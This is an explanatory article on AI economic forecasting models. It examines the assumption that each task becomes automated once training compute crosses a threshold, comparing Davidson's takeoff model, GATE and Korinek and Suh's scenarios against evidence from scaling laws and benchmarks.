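# Does each task become automated once compute crosses a threshold? An assumption in AI forecasting models

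## What does the assumption say?

Several influential models of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy link what AI can do to the amount of computation, or compute, that developers use to build it. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In these models, every task that people do for a living has a compute requirement, called its task threshold. People do the task until developers build an AI system whose compute exceeds the threshold. AI then does the task, and the people move to other work. Forecasters find this useful because, given the thresholds, they can turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of automation. Compute has grown along fairly steady trends, whereas there is no long record of AI taking over human jobs from which to extrapolate.

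Suppose the task of checking an insurance claim against the customer's policy has a threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP, and the compute used for the largest system grows by half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) each year. A year before compute reaches the threshold, developers already use almost a third of the required amount, but clerks still check every claim. A year later, AI checks every claim and the clerks do other work.

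The 10³⁴ figure is only an illustration, but it fits the best-known model of this type. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to get from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. His best guess is that the first 20 percent require 10³² FLOP and all of them require 10³⁶. If the share rises evenly with each order of magnitude, 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for 60 percent, and claims checking is the task at that point in the order. Nobody has worked out a requirement for claims checking itself. Forecasters choose requirements for shares of all tasks, and a particular task's requirement depends only on its assumed place in the order.

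### How to count compute

Developers use training compute once, to produce a model. They and their customers use inference compute, also called runtime compute, each time they run the model. The thresholds mainly concern training compute. Because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, Davidson measures effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. In his example, one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software. A threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP at 2020 efficiency would then take 10³³ physical FLOP in 2025.

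If software progress multiplies compute, then a better algorithm reduces the physical compute needed for every task by the same factor. This rules out an algorithm that cuts the compute needed to train AI for claims checking tenfold but does nothing for contract negotiation. It also rules out a new approach that could do things no amount of 2020-style training would achieve, because Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AI for all cognitive tasks with the ideas of 2020.

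Inference compute affects automation in two ways. The more obvious is that an AI able to check one insurance claim can't handle a million of them without enough computers to run it a million times. Davidson therefore distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it, which requires enough copies to replace everyone who now does the task. He finds that this requirement rarely delays automation, and rough arithmetic shows why. A training run of 10³⁶ FLOP that lasts four months, or about ten million seconds, needs hardware that performs 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Davidson guesses that one copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so the same hardware could run about ten trillion copies.

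Inference can also substitute for training. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this kind of longer "thinking" might cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, combines the largest training run and the gains from inference into one measure of capability. Both refinements change how forecasters calculate the quantity on the scale, but there is still only one scale.

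### The economy as a list of tasks

The other half of the assumption comes from economics. Economists who study automation often treat an economy as a long list of tasks whose outputs combine into total production, and ask whether people or machines do each task. Davidson's list contains cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's job therefore includes cognitive tasks, such as making sense of what the plumber sees, as well as physical ones. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so "20 percent of tasks" means tasks that made up 20 percent of the total value that year.

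Such a list makes it possible to calculate how much automation raises output. If AI takes over half the tasks, the people who did them move to the other half, which doubles the labour on each remaining task. AI produces at least as much as people did on the tasks it took over, so total output doubles, ignoring factories and equipment. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI workers could raise output by up to another factor of four, at which point the tasks still done by people would limit further growth.

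The doubling depends on people changing jobs. If the displaced half of the workforce stopped working instead, output would stay the same until AI produced more than they had. The doubling also depends on a fixed list of tasks, and Davidson concedes that real economies keep adding new ones.

### Four claims

What looks like one assumption is really four, and someone could accept some of them while rejecting the rest:

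1. A single quantity, effective compute, measures how capable an AI system is. Two systems with the same effective compute behind them can do the same tasks.
2. Tasks have a fixed order of difficulty on that scale, so AI acquires them in a set sequence.
3. Each task switches at a point. Below its threshold people do all of it, and above the threshold AI does all of it.
4. Replacement and redeployment follow at once. AI takes up the task wherever people were doing it, and the workers go straight to the tasks that are left.

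If effective compute tracked capability very well, but AI's rate of correct decisions on insurance claims rose gradually from 40 percent to 95 percent over several generations of models, with clerks handling fewer and fewer of the cases, the claim of a sharp threshold would be wrong. Effective compute could still be the right single measure of capability. If an insurer spent five years getting approval for a system that already outperformed its staff, only the claim about immediate replacement would be wrong.

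The people who build these models know that they are simplifying. Davidson lists among his framework's limitations that it includes no lag in deploying AI or in moving workers. Partly for those reasons, he expects the transition to take about 30 percent longer than it does in his simulations. He also gives tasks in software and hardware research slightly lower requirements than tasks elsewhere, rather than using a single schedule for the whole economy. So it is more useful to ask which of the four claims is wrong enough to change a forecast, and in which direction, than to show that the assumption is literally false.

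### What "readily" allows

Davidson's threshold is the point at which AI could *readily* perform a task, not the point at which it first does so in a demonstration. AI can readily perform a task when organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and reorganise the work so that AI can take it on, and when they could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority.

For the insurer, the changes might include connecting the AI to decades of customer records and rewriting the procedure staff use to approve payments. If all this would take three years, claims checking does not cross the threshold, however well the AI reads a policy. A later model might be able to use the records as they are, cutting the work to eight months. The task would then cross the threshold because the AI had become easier to fit into the business. *Readily automating* the task also requires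 enough inference compute to replace all the clerks.

Davidson's definition therefore already allows up to a year for adjustment, which covers the months that companies need to install new technology. Weak AI tends to need more reorganisation around it than strong AI does, so the one-year limit excludes some tasks that weak AI could otherwise automate. This raises the compute required to automate the first 20 percent of tasks and reduces the ratio between the compute required for full automation and for that first 20 percent, which he calls the effective FLOP gap.

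The assumption leaves out two kinds of delay. The first is the year allowed for making the change, which is part of the condition for crossing the threshold but adds no time in the simulation. The simulated economy benefits as soon as the largest training run passes the requirement. The second arises because the condition concerns what organisations *could* do if they made the change a priority. Many will have other priorities, or face regulators and customers who distrust AI. Davidson's shorter companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates what AI could automate from what it is actually used for. He expects about three years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He expects actual use to take roughly ten years to spread from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent,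 provided that the AI systems act as people intend.

### A smooth total from abrupt parts

These models assume that each task becomes automated once effective compute crosses that task's threshold. In *GATE*, for instance, the automation function gives the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. This share rises smoothly because different tasks have different thresholds, not because AI gradually does more of every task.

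Suppose an economy has 100 tasks of equal value. AI can do 20 of them once effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP, and the thresholds for the other 80 are spread evenly, in orders of magnitude, between 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, or 20 tasks per order of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, AI automates ten more tasks a year, or about one every five weeks. Each task is automated all at once, but the share of automated tasks rises steadily from 20 to 100 percent over eight years. With a million tasks instead of 100, the steps in the graph would be too small to see.

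AI could instead take over a growing share of all 80 tasks at the same time, so that after four years it does half of the work in each. The graph would be the same, a straight line that reaches 60 percent in the fourth year, but people would still do part of all 80 tasks, whereas in the version with thresholds 40 more tasks have gone entirely to AI and 40 remain entirely human. A smooth rise in the total is therefore no evidence either way about whether single tasks switch abruptly. Economists would say that automation advances on the extensive margin in the version with thresholds (AI does more tasks) and on the intensive margin in the other (AI does more of each task). *GATE* represents automation on the extensive margin.

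Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, from around 2000, starts with a simple model in which computers do only a small part of the economy's work until suddenly they can take any human job. Hanson thought this unrealistic, so he made automation gradual. He ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers in each. At any moment, computers do every job below a border job in this ranking, and people do every job above it.

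The border between human and computer jobs is clean because Hanson assumes that, within a job, the two kinds of labour are interchangeable at a fixed rate. It therefore pays to use whichever is cheaper, and to mix them only where the costs are exactly equal. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up. If people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the line as in the job a quarter of the way up, Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in four years. His example has computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22 percent a year.

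### Where the idea came from

Hanson was drawing on older work in economics and robotics. The usual starting point in economics is a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which labour does a task until it is automated and capital (in effect, machines) does it afterwards. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended that model to a continuous range of tasks, of which a growing fraction is automated. They call the division between human and machine tasks "stark to keep the model simple", and mention an alternative in which people and machines both contribute to every task and automation shifts the balance towards machines. Economists in this literature adopted the sharp switch for convenience, and none of them present it as a finding about how work changes.

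None of these economists tied the switch to the compute used in training. The roboticist Hans Moravec linked computing power to particular abilities more clearly. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) lists increasing requirements for computer vision, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 to follow a road, and 1,000 would give a robot a coarse sense of the space around it.

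Moravec also came up with a lasting metaphor, in which growing computer performance is water slowly flooding a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He wrote that the water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier, had now reached the foothills, and would cover the peaks within another half century if it kept rising at the same rate. Many of the things people find effortless are on the highest ground, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox.

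In the flood metaphor, the water level is the single measure and the terrain sets the fixed order. The switch is close to sharp, since any given spot is either dry or under water. But Moravec's thresholds are about running a program fast enough, and a slower computer could often do the same job given more time. He noted that finding objects in clutter, a task he put at 10,000 MIPS, took about an hour at 10 MIPS.

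Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, moved the threshold from the compute needed to run a system to the compute needed to train it. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. Her estimate was a probability distribution that included some probability that no amount would be enough. She then forecast when the largest training runs would reach the requirement, given that better algorithms lower it every year. She used a single threshold for the whole transformation and did not address which tasks might be automated earlier.

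Davidson replaced the single threshold with a range. He kept a requirement for full automation, added a lower one for the first 20 percent of tasks, and interpolated between them, so that each share of the economy had its own required level of effective compute. He used Moravec's flood to explain the gap between the two levels, and described the economic part of his model as closest in form to Hanson's. *GATE* has the same basic structure. It uses a simple curve from compute to tasks, chosen for convenience, and says that any other curve could replace it.

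## How do the models turn compute into automated tasks?

A forecaster building such a model has to choose the shape of the automation function, how much compute it takes to run AI on the tasks it can do, and what happens to the people who used to do those tasks.

Forecasters have made these choices differently in three models: the simulation in Davidson's report, *GATE*, and Korinek and Suh's (2024) model of wages and output in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Korinek and Suh define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. The worked examples for the first two models assume Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for all cognitive tasks and an effective FLOP gap of 10⁴.

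### A list of thresholds

Davidson calls his simulation the Full Takeoff Model. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. Each step starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which depends on the dollars spent, the FLOP that a dollar buys and software quality. The program then looks up the share of tasks that AI can perform at that level, checks for enough inference compute to replace the people doing them, and works out how much the economy and its research labs produce with the new mix of people and AI. Some of that output pays for more chips and better software, so the next training run is larger.

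The lookup uses six points. The code takes the seventh root of the effective FLOP gap and calls it "unit", which is about 3.7 when the gap is 10⁴. It then finds each point by dividing the full requirement by unit raised to some power:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Power of unit | Threshold in the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 10³⁶ |
| 50 percent | 4 | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 20 percent | 7 | 10³² |
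| 10 percent | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5 percent | 9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0 percent | 10.5 | 10³⁰ |

The unit raised to the seventh power equals the gap, so the 20 percent point is exactly one gap below the full requirement. The 0 percent point, above which AI starts to take over its first tasks, is one and a half gaps below the full requirement. The range from the 0 percent point to the full requirement therefore covers six orders of magnitude, and the effective FLOP gap covers only the last four.

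The curve gets steeper as it rises. If the points are joined with straight lines on a logarithmic compute scale, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do when that share is below 20 percent, 17.5 when it is between 20 and 50 percent, and 22 when it is above 50 percent. An AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can do 56 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than the 60 percent that a steady rise from 20 to 100 percent would give.

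Because every point is tied to one gap, a forecaster who raises her compute estimate for the hardest tasks can end up lowering it for the easiest. Suppose she decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP, a thousand times more than she had thought, but still believes that 10³² is enough for the first 20 percent. She has to enter a gap of 10⁷, which makes unit equal to 10. The 10 percent point then falls from 1.4 × 10³¹ to 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the 5 percent point falls from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹, even though she has learned nothing about the easiest tasks.

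Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. Growth in the labour and equipment used for hardware research then rises from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. AI reaches the 6 percent threshold at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the standard example but at 5 × 10²⁹ for the pessimistic forecaster, whose investment boom therefore starts with a tenth of the compute.

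### A straight line

Epoch AI later built *GATE* around a simpler curve with three pieces. AI can do a fixed starting share of tasks until effective compute reaches the lower end of the gap. The share then rises in a straight line, again on a scale of orders of magnitude, until compute reaches the full requirement, and it stays at 100 percent after that. Let T be the full requirement, L the lower end of the gap (T divided by the gap) and f₀ the starting share. When effective compute C is between L and T, the share of tasks that AI can do is

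f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log L) / (log T − log L)

The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between L and T that compute has crossed, counted in orders of magnitude. In the example, L is 10³² and T is 10³⁶, so at 10³³ FLOP compute has crossed one of the four orders of magnitude. With an illustrative starting share of 5 percent, AI can then do 5 percent of tasks plus a quarter of the other 95, or about 29 percent. Each further order of magnitude adds almost 24 points, giving about 53 percent at 10³⁴ FLOP and 76 percent at 10³⁵.

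With the same requirement and gap as *GATE*, the Full Takeoff Model gives about 38 percent of tasks automated at 10³³ FLOP. The results differ because the gap starts at a different point in each model. Davidson measures it from the point where AI can do 20 percent of tasks. In the *GATE* equation, it starts from the share AI could already do when the simulation began, so the share at 10³² FLOP is 5 percent rather than 20.

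The default starting share in *GATE* is 10 percent, which would give about 33 percent at 10³³. But the paper's appendix measures the gap from the 20 percent point, as Davidson does, and this fits the equation only if the starting share is also 20 percent. Anyone who copies a gap from one model to the other should check which tasks are already automated where the gap begins.

### When inference makes up for training

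Inference matters more in *GATE* than in the Full Takeoff Model because it helps determine both which tasks AI can do and how much compute each task takes to run.

The compute that goes into the curve is the largest training run, C_T, scaled up by an inference multiplier, ι:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

The multiplier is how many times the minimum compute the AI may use on a task. The parameter m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that can replace one order of magnitude of training. Its default value is 2, so using 100 times as much inference is as good as making the training run ten times larger. If the largest run in the example is 10³² FLOP, AI without extra inference can do only the starting 5 percent of tasks. With 100 times the inference, it performs like a model trained with 10³³ FLOP and can do 29 percent.

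The default maximum for the multiplier is 10⁵, which has the same effect as making the training run about 316 times larger. The 10³² run can then automate tasks with thresholds of up to 3.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or about 64 percent of all tasks. To automate a task with a threshold of 10³⁵ FLOP, the developer has to train a bigger model, however many chips are available to run the existing one. *GATE* takes the 10⁵ limit from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that single techniques usually shift one or two orders of magnitude between training and inference, and that combinations of techniques rarely shift more than a few.

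A task that AI can do only with extra inference is also expensive to run. In *GATE*, the compute that AI needs each year to replace one worker on a task is

R(i) = max(1, threshold of i / C_T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i)

Here i is the task's place in the order of difficulty, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The first part of the formula is a penalty for using a model that is too small for the task, which doesn't apply if the training run has passed the task's threshold. The second part is the minimum compute needed to run the task. By default this is 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest, so γ₀ is 15 and γ₁ is 9.

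In this illustrative example, insurance claims checking comes about 53 percent of the way up the order and has a threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP. Replacing a clerk takes at least about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year. If the largest training run is only 10³² FLOP, 100 times below the threshold, the compute needed to run each "digital worker" rises by a factor of 100 squared, to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. *GATE* estimates that the computers available to run AI at the start of 2025 could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year. If they did nothing but check claims, they could replace roughly 19,000 clerks, or about 190 million once developers had trained a model with 10³⁴ FLOP.

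In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides compute between training and inference to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner uses AI on a task only when the gain is worth the cost. Clerks may therefore keep checking claims after AI becomes able to do it, because they are cheaper. This makes the switch from people to AI less abrupt than the curve suggests.

### A distribution of complexity

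To study how complex people's work is, Korinek and Suh imagine splitting it all into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the ones in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation. O*NET lists teaching economic theory as one task, which Korinek and Suh would split into planning a lecture, recalling the theories, preparing slides, making sense of a student's question, and so on. They prefer to measure a task's complexity by the compute a machine needs to carry it out. Their thresholds therefore concern the compute for running a task, as Moravec's did, whereas Davidson's mainly concern the compute for training.

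Because the tasks are so small, the list can stay the same while the economy changes. On this view, new jobs are new combinations of old tasks, which is a reply to the objection that real economies keep adding tasks. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for AI systems, was new, but it involves deciding on an output, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before.

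An "automation index" marks the highest task complexity that machines can currently handle. It grows exponentially at a fixed rate, by analogy with Moore's law, the trend of computer chips doubling in performance about every two years. Unlike in the other two models, automation doesn't feed back into the growth of compute. Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity no higher than i, so Φ at the current index is the share of tasks that machines can do. In the later *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the shape of this distribution as the key difference between the scenarios that he and Suh simulate.

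Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario uses a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum, so some tasks are always too complex for machines. The share of tasks left to people starts at 39 percent and shrinks by the same proportion each year, which they set at 1 percent. After 20 years, people would still be doing about 32 percent of tasks.

Two other scenarios cap task complexity, on the argument that the human brain can only do a finite amount of computing. The formula is Φ(i) = 1 − (1 − log i / log I_max)^β, where I_max is the complexity of the hardest task. Korinek and Suh set β to 1, which reduces the formula to log i / log I_max, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as in *GATE*. Since the index grows at a constant rate, the share of automated tasks rises by the same number of percentage points each year. Full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and five in the other,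 so the share rises by about 2 points a year in the first and 8 in the second.

The fourth scenario is a weighted average of the two kinds of distribution. Machines take over many tasks in a burst, and then people keep doing a long tail of remaining tasks, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

The simulations never use the number of FLOP that a task takes. In the business-as-usual scenario, the path of automation depends only on the product of the index's growth rate and the rate at which the tail of the distribution thins out. Fast growth in compute with widely spaced tasks therefore gives the same path as slow growth with closely spaced ones. In the scenarios with a maximum, Korinek and Suh choose the number of years until full automation. A forecaster can use their model to work out wages and output along a given path of automation, but not to derive that path from a projection of compute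 alone.

### Where the displaced workers go

In the Full Takeoff Model, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately. At 10³³ FLOP, AI does about 38 percent of cognitive tasks, so each remaining task has 1.6 times as many people working on it. Davidson assigns a fixed share of the economy's work to machines and equipment, and neither people nor AI can take it over.

In *GATE*, workers also move instantly to other tasks by default, so when AI does 29 percent of tasks, each remaining task has about 40 percent more people. Users can instead choose a setting in which each worker can only ever do one task. Then 29 percent of workers leave the labour force for good, and the number of people on the other tasks doesn't change. Epoch AI considers the default relatively aggressive and the alternative extremely conservative.

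To keep the model manageable, the paper left out the intermediate cases, in which workers can retrain but only at some cost. In those cases, the planner would have to decide whether to retrain a claims clerk as a contract negotiator, which would depend on how soon AI would take over contract negotiation. The planner would then have to work out the movement of workers and the investment in AI together.

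Workers also move freely between tasks in Korinek and Suh's model, but they don't always leave the automated ones. On those tasks, one unit of capital (machines, computers and so on) does as much as one unit of labour. If there are K units of capital for every unit of labour, people stay out of the automated tasks only while these make up less than K / (1 + K) of all tasks. The simulations start with K at 4.6, which puts the limit at 82 percent. If automation passed 82 percent before the economy had built more machines, the machines would be spread too thinly over the automated tasks and people would be crowded into the few tasks left. Some people would then go back to automated tasks, and everyone's wage would fall to what a unit of capital earns. So even in a model with sharp thresholds, people can still do part of a task that machines are able to do.

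Korinek and Suh also try versions in which the change is less smooth. In one, a company can't move compute built for one task to another. If a breakthrough makes many tasks automatable at once, no compute is ready for them, so people do all of that work at first and hand it over as the compute arrives. In another version, each worker can manage tasks only up to a certain complexity. Once the automation index passes that limit, the worker has no harder task to move to and earns no more than a machine does. Korinek and Suh also consider a second curve, below the first, for tasks that society keeps for people or automates only after a delay, such as the work of judges and priests.

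### Which choices rest on data

In all three models, evidence supports some of the starting and end points, but there is very little evidence for the shape of the curve between them.

Davidson estimates in several ways how much more compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate 20 percent of them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to close the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from how human test scores vary with brain size suggests about two orders of magnitude. He settles on four, says that anything from one to eight is plausible, and describes the evidence as weak. The evidence also doesn't show where the 5, 10 and 50 percent points should be, and the 6 percent at which investors wake up is another of his guesses.

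*GATE* bases its default starting share of automated tasks, 10 percent, on two figures. Spending on computing had reached about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which in the model corresponds to AI doing about 10 percent of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated that automation caused a net change of about 10 percent in the mix of tasks in the US economy between 1987 and 2017. Epoch AI based its estimate of the least compute needed to run a task on 1990s software that recognised written characters. For the most compute needed, it took an estimate of the human brain's computing power and added one or two orders of magnitude, because the brain is so efficient. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

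The default gap is based on a trend and a guess. Compute grows by about five orders of magnitude in a decade, and several studies expect AI to be able to automate a substantial amount of work by then. Epoch AI estimates that full automation requires about 11 orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run at the start of 2025, which leaves a gap of about six orders of magnitude between substantial and full automation.

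No evidence of this kind supports the straight line, and a smooth curve makes the results easier to compute. If a user makes the gap too small, the share of automated tasks jumps so quickly that the software may fail to find the best plan. Users can also have investors start out unsure which of several curves (five by default) is the true one and revise their beliefs as they watch automation happen. Epoch AI warns users of its online version that the results depend on these assumptions, and that the model is more useful for seeing the general pattern of automation than for its numbers.

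Korinek and Suh chose a starting share of 61 percent because, in their model, it gives workers 66 percent of national income. The share is much higher than in *GATE* because it covers everything that capital of any kind already does. With 1 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, similar to growth in rich countries over the past century. Korinek and Suh had no such record for the scenarios that end in full automation, so they took the periods of five and 20 years from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be that far away.

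## Why expect compute to decide what AI can do?

The idea that compute decides what AI can do is older than the economic models that rely on it. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the human brain that handles vision. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close the gap in about 40 years. The forecast was bold, because a clever enough algorithm might have made so much hardware unnecessary. Epoch AI considers it remarkably accurate in the appendix to *GATE* that defends the use of compute.

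One good forecast about vision is weak evidence for a claim about every task people do. Most of the support for that claim comes from what researchers have since learned by training language models.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a simple formula, called a scaling law, predicts how large a model's errors will be from a few features, such as the number of adjustable values in the model and the amount of text it learns from. Increasing either one takes more compute, so the law also gives the error to expect from a given amount of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. A developer can therefore train a few small models, draw a line through the results and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

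These early laws are now partly out of date. They covered pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general text, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommended split of compute between model size and training text. Developers no longer follow even the revised split closely. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a smaller model trained on more text than recommended can be just as good and costs less to run.

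The trend behind the laws lasted longer than the recipes. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. The models differed greatly in size but probably little in algorithmic quality. The blogger found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did as well as the trend predicted or better.

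Scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text, but no formula converts that into an ability to do a task such as checking insurance claims. Test scores are somewhat closer to real work. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard maths problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Both trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody had good estimates of their compute.

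The last step is that better scores lead to AI automating a larger share of the economy. In *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a March 2025 Future of Life Institute interview about *GATE*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained Davidson's approach. He said that anyone who takes compute scaling seriously might expect each order of magnitude of effective compute to automate another slice of tasks, maybe 10 or 20 percent of the economy, until AI can do everything. He values the models because they show people how soon their separate beliefs about chips, spending and software together imply full automation, but he didn't claim that the scaling argument makes them good at prediction.

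Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu described the same history as a series of jumps in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Over about ten years, compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude and AI gained roughly three big abilities, or about one per three orders of magnitude. These were playing complex games, using language, and reasoning abstractly (which included coding and maths). Compute drives progress in both accounts, but only under the first can a forecaster use the effect of the last order of magnitude to predict the effect of the next. Under the second, she has to guess how many big abilities are still missing.

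### One score for many tests

If a single quantity decides what AI can do, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on others too, and to a large extent this happens. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks of different kinds agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement arises because models released years apart differ on almost any test.

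Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50 percent when the two numbers are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They fitted the numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores on average.

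The most useful result for the modelers is that capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even though Ho and colleagues did not use compute data in the fit. Their average slope implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, in its "high" reasoning setting, has 2.65.

Capability can rise in a straight line on this scale without the number of tasks AI can do rising in a straight line too. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 would mean. Their benchmarks also lean towards maths and reasoning, and leave out much of the work people do for pay.

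In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible explanations for why one number fits benchmark scores so well. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all the abilities and developers can afford to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

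In the deep world, more compute brings AI closer to checking insurance claims even if no developer has thought about insurance. In the contingent world, someone also has to teach AI that task, and a forecast based on compute alone assumes that someone will.

Burnham found that one dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Burnham treats this second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

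A single capability score can hide a model's weakness at particular tasks, and GPT-4.5 is an example. Ho and colleagues scored it at 2.09, above the 1.97 of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6). But in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than this Claude model and saw that as a disaster.

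### A better model from a smaller run

Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

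Post-training, the training a model gets after pre-training, explains this. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match it with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were gaining on it and it couldn't spare the time and experiments.

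This is a serious problem for any threshold stated in physical training compute. Suppose a task had needed slightly more compute than GPT-4.5 used, under the methods used to train GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to fail at it.

Davidson's simulation and *GATE* both start from the largest training run. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. But most of the best models from those years used less than three times GPT-4's compute, and some models with far more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals.

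Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would reach $200 million in eight months, and post-training would no longer be a cheap way to improve a model. GPT-5 also depended on compute outside its final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 is better evidence against measuring compute by the final training run than against compute as a cause of progress.

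But it is hard to say what a better measure would include. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, should the small model's total include the compute that produced the large one? Epoch AI raises this question without settling it. Whatever the answer, a forecaster has to count compute the same way when she sets thresholds and when she projects training runs.

### Paying at run time instead

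More inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run, both in language models and in chess programs, which can search longer. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines several techniques for doing this, and others that do the reverse, such as pruning a trained model so that it needs less compute to run.

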